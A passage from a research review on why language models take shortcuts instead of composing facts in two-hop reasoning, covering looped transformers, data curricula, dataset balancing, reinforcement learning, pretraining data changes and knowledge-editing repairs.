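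The test leaves out the first relation. In our example, the model is given only "Marcus, birthplace" and has to answer "Ashford", even though this is the question of where Marcus himself was born. If the corpus also gave Marcus his own birthplace, a model that treated him as nearly the same as Delia would probably confuse their birthplaces. The theorem is therefore about the transfer of properties between similar names, a much weaker ability than following a named relation.

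Lin, Chen and Xu found signs of the same shortcut in pretrained language models. They fine-tuned the models on single facts, then gave them prompts that skipped a step, such as one about the city where a novel "was born" that didn't mention the author. When a model had learned to answer the full two-hop question correctly, it also gave the right city a higher probability after the incomplete prompt. Correct two-hop answers can therefore depend on a direct link, such as one from the novel to the city, even when the model was fine-tuned only on single facts.

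The order of training may matter too. Xu and colleagues proved that their simplified model transfers a property if it learns the similarity first, but not if it learns the property first. In the proof, the second phase cannot change the layer that represents the names, so late examples can do little to align them. But the effect also appeared when they trained all of GPT-2, which scored 100 percent with the similarity first and 0.7 percent with it last. On everyday analogies, a fine-tuned Qwen-3-8B scored 75 and 34 percent, respectively. These results give some support to acting early, but they concern analogies, and Qwen had already finished pretraining.

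### Why held-out people still do not compose

In Karmim and colleagues' experiments, models never composed facts about held-out people, whatever combined text the researchers added about others. This seems to conflict with the identity bridge result, but the reason may be that the corpora had no examples designed to connect a name as an output with the same name as an input. The theorems predict that composition fails without such examples.

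The number of relations may also matter. Lin, Chen and Xu measure the complexity of a dataset by how many two-hop answers each subject has, and they found that accuracy was already falling as that number rose from one to nine. Karmim and colleagues asked 16 two-hop questions about each person. The comparison is rough because Lin, Chen and Xu varied only the first relation, but it gives little reason to expect that repeating names would have been enough.

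Lin, Chen and Xu argue that ordinary pretraining supplies something like an identity bridge, because text often repeats names and a pretrained model can repeat a word on request. If so, a developer would gain little by adding repetition to a corpus. But when they kept only some of the identity examples and masked or corrupted the others, accuracy closely followed the share they kept, which suggests that each bridge entity needs its own example.

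### Running the same layers again

Looped transformers avoid the location problem without any change to the training text. Kohli and colleagues trained a four-layer model on 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-hop examples, running the layers one, two, four or eight times. They tested it on questions that combined facts it had seen only individually. The model failed completely with one pass, as did an ordinary eight-layer transformer that used as much computation as two passes. With two passes, the looped model learned to answer many of the questions. It reached its final accuracy after about 2,000 rounds through the data with four passes, compared with 7,000 with two.

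These looped models still had many combined examples about other facts. Kohli and colleagues also chose the held-out 5 percent of facts at random from one large network, so an entity in a held-out fact would usually have appeared in other combinations. *DiscoLoop* used a harder test that is closer to Karmim and colleagues' design. It divided 1,000 entities into two groups that shared only their relations, and gave the model combined examples about just one group. A plain looped model correctly answered 71.1 percent of new questions about that group and 8.3 percent about the other.

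The model answered all of its two-hop training questions after two passes but only 8.8 percent of them after one, so it hadn't simply stored the answers. After the first pass, it gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1, even for the held-out group. But its internal state at that point had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the input representation of the same name, so the second pass did not receive the clean name it needs as input.

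This is the mismatch between output and input that the identity bridge addresses, and *DiscoLoop* corrected it without further training. Between the passes, the researchers mixed the internal state with the input representation of the name that the model considered most likely:

new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × representation of the predicted name

Accuracy on the held-out group rose from 8.3 to 25.9 percent with α = 0.1, and accuracy on both groups approached 100 percent with α at about 0.5. The facts were already available to the second pass, so no extra text about the held-out entities was necessary. This is the strongest argument for changing the architecture, because the change removes the need for combined examples for every entity.

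*DiscoLoop* then built a similar correction into the network. In pretraining on real text, the new design had a lower loss and higher benchmark scores than other looped models, but that comparison doesn't measure how often the design takes shortcuts with real facts. Kohli and colleagues cite work by Saunshi and colleagues (2025), who trained models on 250 billion tokens and found that looping favoured reasoning but made the models worse than ordinary models of the same effective depth at memorising facts and predicting text.

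### The cost of longer chains

A model that can combine two facts may still fail with three or four. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on profiles of invented people, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The larger dataset had 500 people and 20 relations. They also trained the models on multi-hop questions, then tested them on new questions about the same people. The table shows how many training questions the models needed to reach at least 80 percent accuracy.

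| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions (%) | Needed with a curriculum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50 | not applicable |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5 | 100,000 |

Accuracy rose abruptly as the training set grew. On three-hop questions, it was 4.9 percent with 100,000 training questions and 94.6 percent with 200,000. On four-hop questions, it was 6.3 percent with 1 million and 100 percent with 2 million. Yao and colleagues tried only a few sizes, including just one for two hops, so the true thresholds may be lower. They describe the growth in required data as exponential. Three chain lengths cannot establish an exact formula, but rapid growth makes sense because each extra hop multiplies the number of relation combinations by 20. When they allowed only one relation in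 each of the first two positions, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. Most of the extra data was therefore needed because of the variety of combinations, and the length of the chain mattered much less.

Yao and colleagues' curriculum started with two-hop questions and added longer ones in stages. This reduced the number of four-hop questions needed from 2 million to 100,000, not counting the easier questions. Mixing all the lengths together from the start helped only modestly. They found that the model first learned to retrieve the early bridge entities and then built later steps on them, so the curriculum avoids some of the difficulty of learning several dependent parts at once. For developers, including the right text in a shuffled corpus may therefore not be enough, and even with the right order, each additional hop requires more resources.

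Longer chains may also need deeper networks. Yao and colleagues found that their model looked up the entities roughly in order, with the first in layer 1 and the second mainly in layers 2 and 3. They proved a lower bound on the number of layers L for a chain of k hops:

L ≥ k / (8 × p × d × H)

Here p is the number of bits of precision, d the width of the network and H the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that where the model attends does not depend on the person in the question, and it applies to the hardest sets of relations. With the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 and 16-bit precision, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. The bound shows that depth must eventually grow in proportion to the number of hops if nothing else changes, but it doesn't explain why a particular 12-layer model fails at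 three hops.

Looping also helps somewhat here. Kohli and colleagues found that looped models could answer questions with more hops than any in their training if they ran for extra passes, but the answers got worse again with too many passes.

### Model size and the complexity of the facts

A model might also take shortcuts because it is too small to do anything else. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, looked for the smallest model that reasons as well as any larger one on a given set of facts. They trained Llama-style models from scratch on networks of facts built from logical rules, then tested them on missing facts that the rules imply. For example, if the training data state that A is B's father and B is C's father, the model should infer that A is C's grandfather.

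To measure the complexity of a network, they imagined walking through it at random along its links. The graph search entropy is the total uncertainty of this walk:

H(G) = number of entities × (log λ + relation entropy)

Here λ, the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, measures how much the network branches. The relation entropy is the uncertainty about which kind of link comes next. If 10,000 entities each have eight links, each of a different kind, then each entity contributes 3 bits for the branching and 3 bits for the relations, for a total of 60,000 bits.

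In their experiments, the best model size rose by about 124 parameters for each additional bit, so this example would need roughly 7.4 million parameters. That rate is equivalent to about 0.008 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated elsewhere that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, or 250 times as much. Their figure concerns stored facts, while the first concerns the difficulty of searching through them, but the gap suggests that a model can have room for its facts and still be too small to reason with them.

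The straight line explained 85 percent of the variation between networks and closely predicted the best size for one network of real facts. Wang, Tan and colleagues also proved that the required size grows in proportion to graph search entropy. But one of their assumptions limits the number of coefficients for each entity to a multiple of its uncertainty, and the upper bound follows almost directly from that. They also used random numbers as entity names. Real names carry clues that might reduce the required size.

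Adding facts to the training data that followed from other facts improved reasoning at first, then made little further difference. Adding more kinds of relation also helped, which Wang, Tan and colleagues attribute partly to fewer spurious correlations. This supports the idea that developers can encourage composition through data, but a richer set of facts also requires a larger model.

### Can balanced data remove the shortcuts?

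If correlations cause shortcuts, one response is to remove the correlations. Gardner and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in tasks requiring real language understanding, no single word should reveal the answer. "Amazing" should not by itself tell a model that a review is positive, because the sentence might be negated or sarcastic. In a dataset with balanced labels, their condition is

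P(answer | one feature) = P(answer)

for every feature. Applied to two-hop questions, it would mean that "Twitter" alone should not make "United States" more likely.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) reply in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that a model can still exploit pairs of words after all the single words have been balanced. Balancing every combination would leave no information to learn from. Balancing can also remove useful knowledge, because much of what looks like a spurious correlation is common sense or knowledge of the world. This objection is especially strong for pretraining, which is partly meant to teach a model facts, such as that Twitter was an American company.

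Gardner and colleagues' position is easier to defend for a dataset that tests or teaches one skill. They also consider small edits to individual examples, which can break a correlation without deleting anything. For two-hop questions, an edit could change both the chief executive's nationality and the answer. Developers would have to use invented facts or clearly marked hypothetical ones to avoid teaching the model falsehoods.

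*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) separates the two issues. A word can correlate with an answer even when changing the word would not change the answer, and it can affect the answer without correlating with it overall. Correlation alone therefore does not identify a harmful shortcut, as the question about Twitter's chief executive also showed.

The balance is already perfect in a parity problem, where each input is +1 or −1 and the answer is the product of them all. Even someone who knows 49 of 50 inputs can do no better than guess. No subset that leaves out an input correlates with the answer, so there is no shortcut to remove, but the task is extremely hard for neural networks to learn from answers alone.

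### Rare demonstrations and reinforcement learning

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) used parity to study what happens when only some training examples show the steps. A worked example gives the running product after each input, and a short example gives only the answer. The model learns the worked examples quickly but can only guess on the short ones, so it gets those right half the time.

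Let p be the share of worked examples. A model that always chose its most likely next token solved the task if p was above about one third, but otherwise did no better than chance. The reason lies in the second token. A worked solution always begins by copying the first input, and a short answer happens to match that input half the time. Once the model has written it, the probability of continuing with a worked solution is

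p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

This exceeds one half only when p is greater than one third. With p = 0.25 it is 0.4, so the model stops after one token and guesses the answer. On problems with 50 inputs, it still did so after 12.8 million training examples.

Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 100 percent with comparatively few further attempts. In the simplest version, the model generates solutions and trains on the correct ones. All the worked solutions are correct but only half of the guesses are, so each round raises the share of worked solutions from p to 2p/(1 + p). Starting at 5 percent, the share rises to 9.5, 17.4, 29.6 and then 45.7 percent, passing the threshold in the fourth round. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that a simplified linear model learns parity efficiently this way unless worked examples are exponentially rare.

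They found a similar pattern with Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics. They first fine-tuned it on data in which only 5 percent of the examples included worked solutions. Reinforcement learning then quickly brought it to the accuracy of a model fine-tuned entirely on worked solutions. These results weaken the case for completely cleaning up pretraining data, because they suggest that a small share of good demonstrations can be enough if later training rewards correct answers.

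The mechanism depends on the shortcut being wrong fairly often. Each round multiplies the odds of a worked solution by 1/s, where s is the probability that the short answer is correct. In parity, s is one half, so the odds double every round. If a shortcut were right 95 percent of the time, doubling the odds would take about 14 rounds. A direct link between Twitter and the United States gives the right answer every time until the chief executive's nationality changes, so rewarding correct answers would not train the model to stop using it.

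## Changing the text of full-size pretraining runs

Most of the experiments so far used small models trained on text that researchers wrote themselves. Developers of full-size models start from trillions of tokens of real text, and they can delete some of it, rewrite it or add to it. Researchers have tried all three with models of several billion parameters. They usually measured memorisation, factual recall or benchmark scores, so most of the results are only indirect evidence about shortcuts.

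### Deleting text

The most common deletion is deduplication, which removes repeated documents and passages. Web text contains many copies of the same notices, news stories and advertisements, and a model is more likely to reproduce a passage that appears many times in its training data. Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a large web corpus. Models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages about a tenth as often as models trained on the original text.

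Deduplication would do little to weaken the link between Twitter and the United States. Most of the many Wikipedia passages that mention both probably differ from one another, so a deduplication tool would keep them.

Developers can also remove a whole subject from the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about a hazardous area of biology. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to put harmless documents back into the last part of training.

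O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing subject, along with models that had been pretrained on unfiltered data and given safeguards afterwards. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the models with safeguards. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, and filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

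This is good evidence that prevention in pretraining can last longer than suppression afterwards, but it concerns knowledge that a developer wants a model to lack. The filtered models could still use the information when the prompt contained it, so the filter removed facts but not the ability to reason with them. To prevent shortcuts, a developer would want to keep the facts and change how the model combines them. The comparison also involved someone deliberately restoring the missing knowledge. A developer who repairs shortcuts has no such opponent, although later fine-tuning could accidentally undo the repair.

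A filter for shortcuts would also be much harder to build. A classifier can learn to recognise a hazardous subject, but a passage that supports a shortcut looks like any other true passage. If a developer deleted all such passages and the answers changed, we could not tell whether the model had lost a shortcut or a fact.

Kandpal and colleagues, who found the correlation between co-occurrence and factual accuracy, ran a deletion test of this kind in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). They grouped trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in C4 and sampled 100 questions from each group. They then deleted all the relevant documents for those questions and trained a new model. Accuracy fell substantially on questions that originally had many relevant documents and changed little on those with few, which the original model also answered badly. The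 new model trained for 30 percent fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall, but that would not explain why the loss was concentrated in the questions with many documents. The test shows that these documents were a cause of the model's factual recall, but it did not measure reasoning.

No published experiment appears to have removed entity pairs from a full-size corpus and then measured multi-hop reasoning. Yang and colleagues instead screened their test questions, keeping only those whose first and last entities never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. This makes shortcuts less likely to inflate a model's score, but it can't show what the model would have learned from different text.

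The missing experiment would need a comparison model trained with the same amount of unrelated text removed, and questions whose bridge entity had changed. Accuracy on ordinary two-hop questions might well fall after the deletion, because the model could no longer use the direct link. That fall would not count against prevention if the model had become better at following a changed chain.

### Rewriting facts

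A developer can also keep a fact and change how the text presents it. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) compared two ways of writing the same invented facts. They made up 20 countries, each with a capital famous for an animal. For example, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, which is famous for its lion.

The "narrative" version states each fact directly in ten different wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The "referencing" version only implies the fact. For example, a passage might describe Northbridge as red and Copperton as green, then say that the capital city of Andoria is green. The colours mean nothing outside the passage, and the other cities in it appear with Andoria as often as Copperton does.

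Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on each version. To check what the models had learned, they compared the probability of the right city in a true statement with its probability in the negated one:

negation ratio = P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

A model that has only linked the names should give a ratio near 1 (a logarithm near 0), because the names are the same in both sentences. For Llama 3 8B, the logarithm of the ratio was 0.003 after training on the narrative version, so the word "not" made almost no difference. After training on the referencing version, the logarithm was 3.4.

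The models also differed greatly on two-hop questions, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for:

| Model | Single facts, narrative (%) | Single facts, referencing (%) | Two-hop, narrative (%) | Two-hop, referencing (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 | 100 | 38.8 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, with LoRA | 100 | 97.5 | 35.0 | 91.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 100 | 95.0 | 36.2 | 81.2 |

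The gain was smaller with recent facts about the real world. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 61.3 percent of multi-hop questions after training on ordinary statements of these facts and 74.6 percent after training on the referencing version. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 77.9 and 85.7 percent.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the missing co-occurrence, but the referencing text also gives the model practice at using each fact. Predicting "green" is already a two-step problem, because the model has to work out that the capital of Andoria is Copperton, the bridge entity, and then find Copperton's colour in the passage. Karmim and colleagues' implicit sentences also left out the bridge entity, but a model could learn them by storing the final answer. That would not help here, because the colour changes from passage to passage. The experiment does not separate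 the effect of this practice from that of keeping the names apart.

Either explanation gives developers some reason to hope that wording can prevent shortcuts, but Zhang and colleagues taught these facts to models that had already finished pretraining. They leave pretraining to future work and expect that learning facts efficiently would be harder from scratch, before a model has good representations of language. They generated their text from templates and note that converting ordinary documents might require complex rewriting by another language model.

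They also tried a repair that left the narrative text unchanged. After fine-tuning, they reset the upper two thirds of the layers to their earlier weights and trained again on the same text. This raised the two-hop accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 38.8 to 51.2 percent, a much smaller gain than they got from rewriting the text.

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) describes EntiGraph, a method for rewriting whole documents. It extracts the entities from a small collection of documents and has a language model write new passages about how they are related. GPT-4 produced 455 million tokens from 1.3 million tokens of source text. The researchers then continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on this synthetic text. The model's accuracy on questions about the documents rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that training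 on the full set provided 80 percent of the gain the model gets from having the documents available when answering.

EntiGraph deliberately puts related names side by side, which Ju and colleagues would say creates opportunities for shortcuts. It may also help composition, since a fact that appears in many contexts is more likely to appear where a model has to use it as a second hop. The questions tested knowledge of the source documents, not whether an answer changes when the bridge entity does, so the results don't show which effect is larger. The method also suits small, specialised collections better than whole corpora, because expanding 15 trillion tokens 350-fold is infeasible.

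### Adding reasoning data

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) report the largest controlled experiment on adding text. They pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 1 trillion tokens. The baseline was trained only on general web text, mathematics and code. For the other three, 20 percent of the tokens came from questions with worked answers.

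These questions came from two collections. The large one has 336 billion tokens and covers mathematics, code, science and general reasoning. Its quality is mixed, and its answers average about 550 tokens. The small one has 1.2 million examples, mostly in mathematics, written by strong models. Its answers average more than 10,000 tokens. One model got its reasoning data from the small collection, another from the large one, and the third from both.

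Akter and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on 4.8 million examples from the small collection. They put the baseline and the model trained on both collections through reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could verify. The table gives average scores, which are comparable only within a column because the tests changed between stages.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
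| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| None, with twice the fine-tuning data | not applicable | 34.0 | not tested |
| Small collection | 55.0 | 37.3 | not tested |
| Large collection | 64.1 | 46.7 | not tested |
| Both collections | 64.1 | 51.0 | 56.7 |

The final lead was about 19 points. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the model pretrained on both collections scored 45.2 percent and the baseline 12.3 percent. Adding the small collection to the large one did not change the average score after pretraining but raised it by 4 points after fine-tuning. Akter and colleagues call this a latent effect of high-quality data. The gain could also be due to repetition, because the fine-tuning examples came from the same small collection.

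Some of the final lead may have come from the baseline getting worse. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 61.7 percent after pretraining to 41.1 percent at the end, while the other model's score rose from 65.4 to 72.9 percent. The researchers used different testing software at the two stages, so the baseline's actual decline may have been smaller. Still, the gap between the models grew from 4 points to 32, which is hard to explain by differences in their performance at the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning on very long answers may have harmed the baseline.

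None of these tests can show that a model takes fewer shortcuts. They score final answers, usually after the model has written out its steps, and they don't change a fact in the middle of a chain to see whether the answer changes. A model could even improve its score by learning a better shortcut, because shortcuts such as ignoring the order of subtraction often give the right answer. Because of this risk, O'Brien and colleagues made stricter subsets of the public multiple-choice test they used.

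Akter and colleagues suggest that reasoning data helps a model develop internal representations of abstract and logical structures. They may be right, but they inferred this from the scores and did not examine the models' internal states.

### Unequal exposure to reasoning data

The paper's strongest claim is that fine-tuning cannot make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. To test this, Akter and colleagues doubled the baseline's fine-tuning data. The baseline then averaged 34.01, still 3.32 points behind the weakest model pretrained with reasoning data, which used the small collection.

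About three quarters of that gap comes from code, which makes up a quarter of the average and is measured by a single benchmark. The baseline was 10.2 points behind in code, 2.5 in mathematics and 1.4 in following instructions, but 0.7 points ahead in science.

The baseline had also seen far less reasoning data in total. If we take the average answer in the small collection to be 10,000 tokens long, the amounts are roughly:

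baseline with doubled fine-tuning: 2 × 4.8 million × 10,000 = 96 billion tokens

model pretrained on the small collection: (20% × 1 trillion) + (4.8 million × 10,000) = 248 billion tokens

So the model that stayed ahead had seen about 2.6 times as much reasoning text, down from more than 5 times before the doubling. The true average is somewhat above 10,000 tokens, which would make the ratio a little smaller, but the average would have to be about 42,000 for the totals to match.

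Both models trained on the same 1.2 million examples, which total 12 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each. One model went through them about 17 times in pretraining and 4 more times in fine-tuning, and the baseline went through them 8 times.

Akter and colleagues define the problem as dividing a fixed budget of reasoning data between the two stages:

total budget = reasoning data in pretraining + reasoning data in fine-tuning

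The catch-up test did not keep this total fixed, so we can't tell from it whether the baseline fell short because its reasoning data came late or because there was less of it.

The scores give some reason to suspect that the amount of reasoning text explains the gap between the models. Akter and colleagues report that doubling the fine-tuning data raised the baseline by 7.39 points, but they calculate this from a lower score than the one they report for the baseline with the same fine-tuning data. Using the matching score, the gain is 4.1 points. If another doubling helped as much, the baseline would reach 38.1 and overtake the other model's 37.3, after training on 192 billion tokens of reasoning text to the other model's 248 billion. Another doubling might well help less, especially with so much repetition, but the published results don't rule out the baseline overtaking the other model.

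The models trained on the large collection had a much bigger lead over the baseline with doubled fine-tuning, at 12.7 and 16.9 points. But they were also trained on many examples that the baseline was not given at any stage, so their advantage could come from the variety of the examples, the amount or the timing.

The result is still useful to a developer because it suggests that fine-tuning of an ordinary length will not make up for 200 billion tokens of missing reasoning data. More fine-tuning of the same kind does not always help either. When Akter and colleagues doubled the amount of fine-tuning on the large, mixed-quality collection, the average score hardly changed and the mathematics score fell by 4.9 points. A developer could also add the 200 billion tokens in mid-training, but the experiment did not test this.

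### The same amount at different times

Three smaller experiments come closer to isolating the effect of timing. Huang and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters on web text about mathematics and a collection of worked solutions. They introduced the solutions at different points in training but always kept them at 20 percent of all tokens. They then measured the model's prediction error on the solutions in GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

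| Share of training before solutions start (%) | Share of solutions after that (%) | Prediction error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 1.744 |
| 20 | 25 | 1.754 |
| 40 | 33 | 1.771 |
| 60 | 50 | 1.853 |
| 80 | 100 | 2.411 |

Starting early worked best, and Huang and colleagues recommend mixing in reasoning data from the beginning. But waiting until 40 percent of the way through training increased the error by only 0.027. The large increases came when solutions replaced most or all of the other text. In a separate experiment, a constant share of 10 or 20 percent solutions worked best. At 50 percent, the error was about the same as with no solutions, and training only on solutions was far worse. The models that started late may therefore have done worse more because of the high share of solutions than because of the delay. Huang and colleagues also did no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning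 afterwards, so a later stage might have removed the differences.

*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) found a clearer effect of timing with a different kind of data. The researchers trained a 135-million-parameter model on an abstract task called Stack at one of five points before, during or after its training on educational web text. Question answering improved most when the abstract phase came first and did not improve on average when it came last, even with the best learning rate tried. Extra phases later in training had mixed effects. These results support acting early. However, putting the abstract phase first also leaves the most time for training on ordinary text to build on it, and an abstract task has no facts for a model to combine.

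Developers may be able to combine changes to pretraining with later training. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of pretraining text and 510 million tokens of worked puzzles. They compared the usual arrangement, which puts the puzzles between pretraining and reinforcement learning, with one that mixes them into the last part of pretraining and keeps using them during reinforcement learning. With the same total computation, the model trained the second way was more accurate and solved more of the puzzles at least once in 16 attempts. The reinforcement learning included new combinations of the operations shown in the worked puzzles, so this experiment comes closer to testing composition than most of the others. However, the models wrote out their solutions, and the puzzles did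 not have to be in the pretraining text from the start.

### Two hops after a trillion tokens

Few full-size pretraining experiments have tested latent reasoning directly. In one that did, *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. The text was the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, a web corpus in which Nvidia used a language model to rephrase many of the documents. The experiment is therefore a full-size example of training on rewritten text, and the rewriting seems to improve scores on standard benchmarks. Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter models scored 3 and 7 points higher with this corpus than with two filtered web corpora that had not been rephrased.

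The two-hop test has seven sentences. Three give people's birth years, such as "Ann was born in 1987". Three more say that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The last is "Bob was born in the year of", which the model must complete without writing any intermediate steps. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3 percent accuracy.

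The best 8-billion-parameter transformers got about 50 percent right. If they solved some questions and guessed the rest, they solved about a quarter:

0.25 + (0.75 × 1/3) = 0.50

Most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu spread 500 tokens of unrelated text among the sentences. All the other models were within 5 points of guessing even without the extra text. But every model trained on 1 trillion tokens correctly answered at least 99 percent of single-fact questions, which asked for a birth year that the prompt stated directly. Adding worked examples to the prompt or using other kinds of two-hop question did not noticeably help.

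Changing the architecture did not solve the problem either. Half of the models had Canon layers, which pass information directly between neighbouring tokens. These layers improved the transformers' benchmark scores in every comparison, but neither they nor hybrid designs that combined attention with recurrent layers made two-hop answers reliable. None of these models was a looped transformer, the design that worked best in the small experiments.

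Unlike Ju and colleagues' questions, this test supplies all the facts in the prompt. The names and years are random, so the training text contains no direct link between Bob and 1987. The poor results therefore show a missing ability rather than the use of stored shortcuts. They still matter for prevention, because a model that cannot take two steps internally would have few other ways to answer if a developer removed its shortcuts.

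These results also show that a benchmark average can be a poor measure of composition. One of Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter transformers matched Llama 3.1 8B on ten standard tests after training on about a fifteenth as many tokens, but it still failed about half the time on a question that a child could work out on paper.

Allen-Zhu recommends putting reasoning examples, including simple two-hop ones, into pretraining well before the first trillion tokens. Allen-Zhu argues that a model should prepare for reasoning while it acquires knowledge, because its internal organisation may be difficult to change later. The experiments did not test this advice. All 64 models were trained on text from the same corpus, and no version added two-hop examples early or late. None of the models received fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

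The recommendation relies instead on the earlier small experiments with invented biographies and arithmetic. But in the arithmetic experiments, corrected mistakes helped about as much when they appeared only in the second half of a longer pretraining run. This supports including the examples during a long stage of training, but not necessarily near the beginning.

### Cost and current practice

Each of Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter runs took about 40,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200 chips and cost roughly $100,000. All 64 runs took about 1.2 million GPU-hours, or about $3 million at the same price, and development took nearly as many more. Allen-Zhu therefore tried two or three learning rates for each design instead of repeating runs with different random seeds.

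These prices help explain why nobody seems to have tested Ju and colleagues' recommendation at full size. Even a simple test, with three training runs on an ordinary corpus and three on an altered one, would cost about $600,000. A 1.3-billion-parameter model costs less than a fifth as much to train, but Allen-Zhu's models of that size scored close to chance on two-hop questions, so an experiment at that scale could detect a large improvement in composition but not a decline. Experiments with invented text cost 100 to 1,000 times less per run, which is why so much of the evidence comes from them.

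Researchers can save money by restarting pretraining from a saved model and changing only the text used from that point on. Nadkarni and colleagues did this with single facts in OLMo 2, and Huang and colleagues did it in their timing experiment. The method works for testing changes late in pretraining, but testing a change at the beginning would require paying for the whole run.

Developers add reasoning and instruction data at different stages of training. For its 2026 model, the K2 Team concentrated reasoning text most heavily in mid-training, roughly the last ninth of the tokens before post-training. Huang and colleagues describe two other recent open recipes, in which the developers of Olmo 3 added instructions and written reasoning during mid-training, while Nvidia put examples in the style of fine-tuning data into the pretraining of Nemotron 3 Nano.

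No one can tell from a finished model whether its developer added reasoning text at the best point in training. To find out, the K2 Team would have to train the same model again with that text at a different point, and each attempt would use about 17 times as many tokens as one of Allen-Zhu's 1-trillion-token runs.

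## Repairing models after pretraining

Most people who find a shortcut in a model can't pretrain it again, so they have to repair it. The second premise of Ju and colleagues' claim is that such repairs are incomplete. Some repairs change a few weights to correct one fact, while others train the model to handle a whole class of questions differently. The premise holds much better for single-fact repairs than for the broader training.

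### Switching off neurons

The most direct repair is to find the neurons behind a shortcut and set them to zero. Ju and colleagues tried this on the chains whose end names co-occur more than ten times. They asked three versions of each multi-hop question, used the Knowledge Neurons method to find the neurons that contributed most to the answer, and zeroed those common to all three. The table compares knowledge editing results before and after this erasure.

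| Model and editing method | Shortcut failures before (%) | Shortcut failures after (%) | Successes before (%) | Successes after (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J, MEND | 25.83 | 25.35 | 29.15 | 29.62 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 18.80 | 17.52 | 13.67 | 15.77 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 25.92 | 22.13 | 12.53 | 14.05 |
| LLaMA-2, MEND | 31.06 | 21.47 | 24.97 | 23.75 |
| LLaMA-2, ROME | 32.10 | 25.36 | 17.66 | 19.18 |
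| LLaMA-2, MEMIT | 29.34 | 22.12 | 17.46 | 20.13 |

Shortcut failures fell in all six comparisons, by less than 4 points on GPT-J and by 7 to 10 points on LLaMA-2. Successes rose much less, so models that stopped giving the old answer usually did not give the new one instead. With MEMIT on LLaMA-2, shortcut failures fell by 7.2 points but successes rose by only 2.7. Shortcut failures fell most with MEND on LLaMA-2, but the success rate dropped slightly.

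The erasure also made some shortcuts less consistent without removing them. With MEND on LLaMA-2, the share of chains that produced the old answer on all three wordings fell from 17.8 to 5.5 percent, but the share that did so on only one or two wordings rose from 13.3 to 16.0 percent.

Even the fall in shortcut failures is hard to interpret. A failure counts as a shortcut failure only if the model gets each individual fact right, so erasing neurons would also lower the count if it damaged the model's knowledge of those facts. The table doesn't report accuracy on individual facts, so this can't be ruled out. Because the method selects neurons that matter to the whole multi-hop question, it could also have switched off some that the model needs for a genuine second step.

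Ju and colleagues accept that nobody could review the neurons for every multi-hop fact. An engineer would have to suspect a particular chain of facts before erasing anything, and there are far more chains than single facts.

### Editing the second hop

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, looked for another reason why edited models keep their old answers. In their example, an edited model names Hartford instead of Madrid as the capital of Spain, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship.

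Researchers used the logit lens to read GPT-J's internal states as it answered two-hop questions. The bridge entity, which links the two hops, was easiest to read at layers 15 to 17, and the answer at layers 21 to 24. When they suppressed the bridge entity's name in layers 17 to 19, the right answer became less likely. Editing methods assume that a model stores facts in its feed-forward parts, and the researchers found a similar effect in those parts of layers 17 to 21. Earlier research had found that when the model is asked directly for Spain's capital, it looks up the answer in much shallower layers. Ordinary editing methods change only those shallow layers, so after an edit to Spain's capital, the deeper layers keep the old one.

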